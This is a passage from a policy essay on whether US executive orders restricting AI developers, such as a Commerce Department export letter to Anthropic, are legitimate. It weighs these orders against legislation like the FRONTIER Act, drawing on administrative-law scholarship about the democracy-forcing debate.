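R Street warns that any later administration could use such an order against any AI company that becomes inconvenient. The warning is reasonable, because Commerce withdrew the letter before a court could rule on it. The restriction was brief, but that does little to reassure developers if a new one could be imposed at any time.

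The main reply is that the government must act quickly in an emergency. If attackers were using a model to shut down hospitals, it could not spend months collecting public comments. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if it does so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Urgency is a good reason to act without advance notice, but not to withhold the reasons a week later or leave an order without an end date. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act quickly but require findings, hearings and short time limits. Until Congress passes something like it, officials who face an urgent danger have only their existing powers. The export statute permits them to act through an unpublished letter to one company but does not require it, so they could still meet much of the objection by publishing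 their criteria and applying them to every developer.

### Does executive action let Congress off the hook?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether officials should apply old laws to new problems. Adler and Walker (2020) worry about agencies using powers for purposes Congress never considered when it granted them. Pierce (2020) shares the concern and extends it to the president, citing Trump's use of a 1962 trade law. On this view, courts should read old powers narrowly so that Congress has to decide important questions itself, an approach some scholars call "democracy-forcing".

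Freeman and Spence answer that a court cannot force a polarised Congress to legislate. If judges reject an agency's policy and Congress does nothing, the old policy continues, even though no current majority chose it. The delay also harms the public. In the energy and climate disputes they studied, Congress resolved an agency's problem only once, in 2005, when it told the energy commission how to deal with market manipulation. They chose these fields because they knew them best, so these disputes are better evidence that inaction is possible than of how common it is.

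The Food and Drug Administration's failed attempt to regulate cigarettes may have helped produce the statute that later allowed it. The agency tried to regulate them under its power over drugs, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it could not. Nine years later, Congress gave it the power to do so, with a programme similar to the one the agency had first proposed. This sequence seems to support the democracy-forcing view, but Freeman and Spence doubt that Congress would have acted without the agency's earlier work, which had exposed how companies manipulated nicotine levels.

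The same could happen with AI if reports required by an executive rule revealed a serious danger legislators had not known about. If the reports only reassured them, the rule could have the opposite effect.

Export controls offer some evidence that executive action can relieve pressure on Congress to legislate. Congress took seventeen years to replace the statute that expired in August 2001, while emergency powers kept the controls in force. The attacks of 11 September also changed Congress's priorities, so the emergency order was not the only cause of the delay. Still, exporters and officials could manage without a new law, and few people lost much by waiting. The White House Accord could likewise give members of Congress a reason to postpone a difficult vote on AI, although it is too new to tell.

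Harsh or erratic executive action may instead increase the pressure on Congress to legislate. Freeman and Spence reason that Congress is most likely to act when an agency moves policy so far from the centre that enough members of both parties want it changed. The Anthropic letter had some of this effect. The Cato Institute and R Street, which are usually wary of regulation, responded by asking for a more predictable framework, and the Cato commentary called on Congress to pass one. AI companies also gained a reason to support a statute that would limit what officials can do to them.

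The FRONTIER Act came less than six weeks after the letter, but its sponsors had published their first draft eight days before the letter was sent. The letter therefore influenced, at most, the bill's limits on emergency orders.

Courts now give officials less room to act in place of Congress than they did when Freeman and Spence wrote. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, argued that judges were more sympathetic to new readings of old laws in fields where Congress had proved unable to legislate, though the old wording often fitted the new problem badly. Freeman and Spence likewise relied on judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, which the Supreme Court stopped requiring in 2024. In 2022, the Court had limited how far the Environmental Protection Agency could go on climate change in *West Virginia v. EPA*. A Cato article concludes that this decision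 made it harder for agencies to base new climate policies on powers that Congress had created for other problems.

Spence argues in *Naïve Administrative Law* that Congress should decide what the government is trying to achieve but may leave agencies to decide how, even when the "how" is controversial and important. Applied to AI, this distinction supports some uses of an old law but not others. The Defense Production Act sets a goal of maintaining the industrial capacity that national defence needs, and a survey of AI developers is a plausible means to it. But if officials used the Act to decide which models the public may have, they would also be choosing a new goal.

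Congress may also find it harder to take back a power once a president has claimed it, because the president can veto a bill that limits that power. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders would face this problem, because they would bind the president who signed them into law.
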